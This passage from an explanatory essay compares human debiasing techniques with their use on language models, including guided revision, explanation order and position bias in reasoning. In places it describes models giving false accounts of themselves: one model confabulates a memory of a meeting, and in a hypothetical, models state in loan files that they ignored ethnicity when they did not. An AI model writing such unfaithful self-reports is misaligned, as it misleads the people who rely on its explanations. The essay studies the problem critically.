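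A larger replication by Forscher and colleagues (2017), with 292 people, was only partly successful. Implicit bias fell just as much in people who didn't get the training. The training did make people more concerned about discrimination and more likely to notice bias in others. When the researchers contacted some participants again two years later, those who had been trained were more likely to object publicly to an essay that endorsed racial stereotypes. So the training seems to change what people notice and say more reliably than their scores on the implicit test.

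*Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) turned Devine's five practices into procedures that a model can follow in writing. The table shows how each would apply to the claim that women are too emotional to lead.

| Practice | Steps for the model |
|---|---|
| Stereotype replacement | Recognise the stereotype, reflect on why it may be wrong, replace it with a neutral statement |
| Counter-stereotypical imaging | Recognise the stereotype, imagine a calm and decisive female leader, add details about her |
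| Individuation | Attend to one person instead of the group, gather facts about her, adjust the judgment |
| Perspective taking | Adopt the viewpoint of a woman in charge, simulate what she experiences, use it in the answer |
| Positive contact | Recall a good experience of working with a female leader, describe it, draw a lesson from it |

The researchers tried three ways of teaching these procedures to Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B. They put a worked example in the prompt, fine-tuned the model on 500 worked examples, or had the model answer freely and then revise its answer by following the steps. They also combined some of these methods. They measured bias with five standard tests, including one made up of questions about people that can't be answered from the information given. A model's score on each test was its distance from an unbiased model's score.

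Guided revision, with and without fine-tuning beforehand, took the top two average ranks on all three models, ahead of 11 earlier debiasing methods. In the best case, the average bias score was 2% and the model still answered 90% of a set of reasoning questions correctly, whereas some of the earlier methods reduced bias only by making the model much worse at reasoning. Fine-tuning alone helped much less. When the training examples were only about gender, bias about other characteristics also fell, by up to 14.8%.

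### Why did all five practices work equally well?

Raj and colleagues compare the practices in detail for one model, Llama 3.1 8B, and all five reduced its bias by similar amounts. They conclude that the benefit comes from the "cognitive framing as a whole" and not from any one practice.

Methods of this kind vary in how well they work on people. Lai and colleagues (2014) tested 17 ways of reducing implicit racial bias on more than 17,000 people, and only eight worked. Examples that contradicted a stereotype were among the more effective, while taking another person's perspective did little. The measures are too different to compare directly, but if the practices affected models as they affect people, we might expect some to work clearly better than others.

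A simpler explanation is that all five procedures make the model write several sentences about a stereotyped claim before it gives a fairer answer. That may be enough to indicate what kind of answer the researchers want, whatever the steps in between. The best comparison would be an equally long request to revise the answer, without any psychological content. If that worked as well, the details of Devine's practices would be irrelevant. The procedures' advantage over the best earlier methods, including a simpler self-debiasing prompt, was already smaller on Llama 3.3 70B than on the other two models.

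Positive contact is the strangest of the five methods to use on a model. It relies on the theory that people become less prejudiced when they get to know members of another group, and a model has no such experiences to recall. In the published example, the model still describes a woman who listened to her team's concerns while leading it under pressure, and then says that "this experience" challenges the stereotype. A neurologist would call this a confabulation if a patient said it about a meeting that never happened.

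Yet positive contact was among the most effective practices on Llama 3.1 8B, and the best at reducing types of bias that were missing from the training examples. Psychologists have also tried having people imagine meeting members of another group, so an invented meeting might have some use. But the model describes the meeting as a memory, so a method can evidently make a model's answers fairer by having it write something false about itself.

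### Asking for reasons

Wilson and Schooler (1991) found that asking people to explain a choice before they make it can make their choices worse, even though it sounds like a good way to make them more careful. They had students taste five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. The ratings of students who just tasted the jams had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings. For students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, the average correlation was 0.11.

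Wilson and Schooler argue that people don't know exactly why they like a jam, so they write down reasons that come easily to mind and are easy to put into words, such as how chunky it is. People then adjust their opinion to fit those reasons. If so, confabulated reasons can misdescribe a preference and also lead people to replace it.

Asking for reasons also changes what models choose. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) had three models play American residents with a given political party and housing situation, and asked if they would support affordable housing an eighth of a mile or two miles from home. Each model answered the same questions with no explanation, with one after the choice, and with one before it. The table shows how many of the 360 choices in each format differed from the choice the model made without explaining.

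| Model | Explanation after the choice | Explanation before the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.6% | 29.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 35.3% |

The first column shows roughly how often the choice changes just because of randomness or the wording of the request. This accounts for most of the changes in the second column for Phi-4 but few of them for Qwen and Gemma, so giving reasons first must have affected those two models' choices. Gemma's support for the housing fell by about a third of a point on a four-point scale, and Qwen's fell by about half as much.

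All three models also mentioned distance more often when they explained first, by 14 to 34 percentage points. This looks like the jam study, with distance as the reason that is easy to put into words. But the housing questions have no right answer, so we can't say the choices got worse. Cai and colleagues also caution that the explanations don't measure the models' internal reasoning.

### Reasoning can enlarge a position bias

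Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had models choose between investment portfolios that differed in expected return and risk. They estimated how much a model favoured the portfolio listed first, then repeated this with four small models told to reason before choosing.

They express this preference as a number *α*, which they add to the log of the odds of choosing the first portfolio. If the two portfolios are equally attractive, the probability of choosing the first is 1 / (1 + exp(−*α*)). The table shows their estimates of *α* converted into these probabilities.

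| Model | Answered at once | Reasoned first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 93% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67% | 89% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 59% | 82% |
| Qwen3 8B | 58% | 24% |

Reasoning made the models more decisive in general, but that doesn't fully explain why their response to position grew. In Llama, the effect of position became about 15 times as large, while the effect of the expected return became about five times as large. The other three models show the same pattern to a lesser degree.

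Qwen's switch to favouring the second portfolio is less remarkable because its preference also reversed without any reasoning when Buchanan and Foster used a different selection of portfolios.

When the models answered immediately, position mattered only if the choice was close. It never decided the outcome when one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, but it decided 42% of choices between portfolios of about equal value. Nisbett and Wilson's stockings were the extreme case of a close choice because they were identical. Buchanan and Foster suggest that models may use reasoning to rationalise a position bias instead of correcting it. A model that leans towards the first portfolio could argue for it and then choose it because of that argument.

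Reasoning sometimes reduces bias. Karvonen and Marks found that it reduced racial and gender bias in hiring decisions, and in Lyu and colleagues' experiment, step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's average on the medical questions from 32% to 50%. Reasoning may help when the model can recognise something in the question as irrelevant and set it aside. The order of a list is harder for both models and shoppers to notice.

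### A shared mechanism, or just good instructions?

Specific procedures have generally worked better than general warnings, both in people and in models. Lord and colleagues' students benefited from considering the opposite but not from trying to be objective, and guided revision and rewriting helped models more consistently than warnings did. This advice from psychology is therefore useful for models too, though possibly for different reasons. People may ignore a request to be fair because they believe they already are, whereas a procedure may help a model by making it write text that leads to a fairer answer.

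Huang and colleagues looked for the biases inside two of their models. They first trained a simple classifier to tell from the models' activations whether a prompt was biased or debiased. It was right more than 99% of the time, even at the earliest layer, where the model has hardly begun to process the text. They realised that it was detecting the debiasing instruction itself, which appeared only in the debiased prompts, rather than the instruction's effect on the model.

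They then added an instruction about the same mental shortcut to both kinds of prompt, recommending it in one and warning against it in the other. The classifier was still right about 98% of the time. This is better evidence, but the classifier could still be detecting which advice the prompt contains.

They also took the pattern in the models' activations that distinguished the two kinds of prompt and subtracted it, which reduced biased answers by 26–32%. But subtracting random patterns worked almost as well, with a difference of only 1.6%. This makes it hard to argue that they had found the cause of the biases, let alone one that people share.

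A better test would use a case where a debiasing method fails in people for a known reason. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) studied hindsight bias, the feeling that a past event was bound to happen. It is easy to think of two ways an event could have turned out differently, but people who tried to think of ten found it hard and became more convinced that the outcome had been inevitable, apparently because they took the difficulty as a sign that there were few alternatives. A model can list ten alternatives without obvious difficulty. If its hindsight bias kept shrinking as the list grew, the method would be working through the content of the list alone. If the bias came back at ten, that would be a surprising similarity to people, although the model might have learned the pattern from descriptions of the experiment.

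### Did anyone check the explanations?

None of these experiments on models measured whether the explanations were faithful. Lyu, Huang, Raj and their colleagues scored the models' answers. Hills quoted ChatGPT's criticism of its own replies but didn't test whether the stereotypes it mentioned had produced those replies. Cai and colleagues counted the topics in the explanations. Buchanan and Foster didn't report whether the models' reasoning mentioned position.

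Reducing a bias can make an explanation more faithful even if its wording stays the same. If an applicant's religion no longer affects the decision, an explanation doesn't need to mention it to be faithful. But reducing a bias only partly could make some explanations worse. Suppose ethnicity changes 60 loan decisions in every thousand, and a warning reduces this to 20. If the model also starts to write in every file that it disregarded ethnicity, the explanations for those 20 applicants will contain a false statement, when previously they would just have left ethnicity out.

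Researchers could check for this by running the counterfactual test on Arcuschin and colleagues' paired loan files with and without each debiasing method. They would need to count denials separately from admissions, because the original measure counts both as mentions and would score false denials as an improvement.
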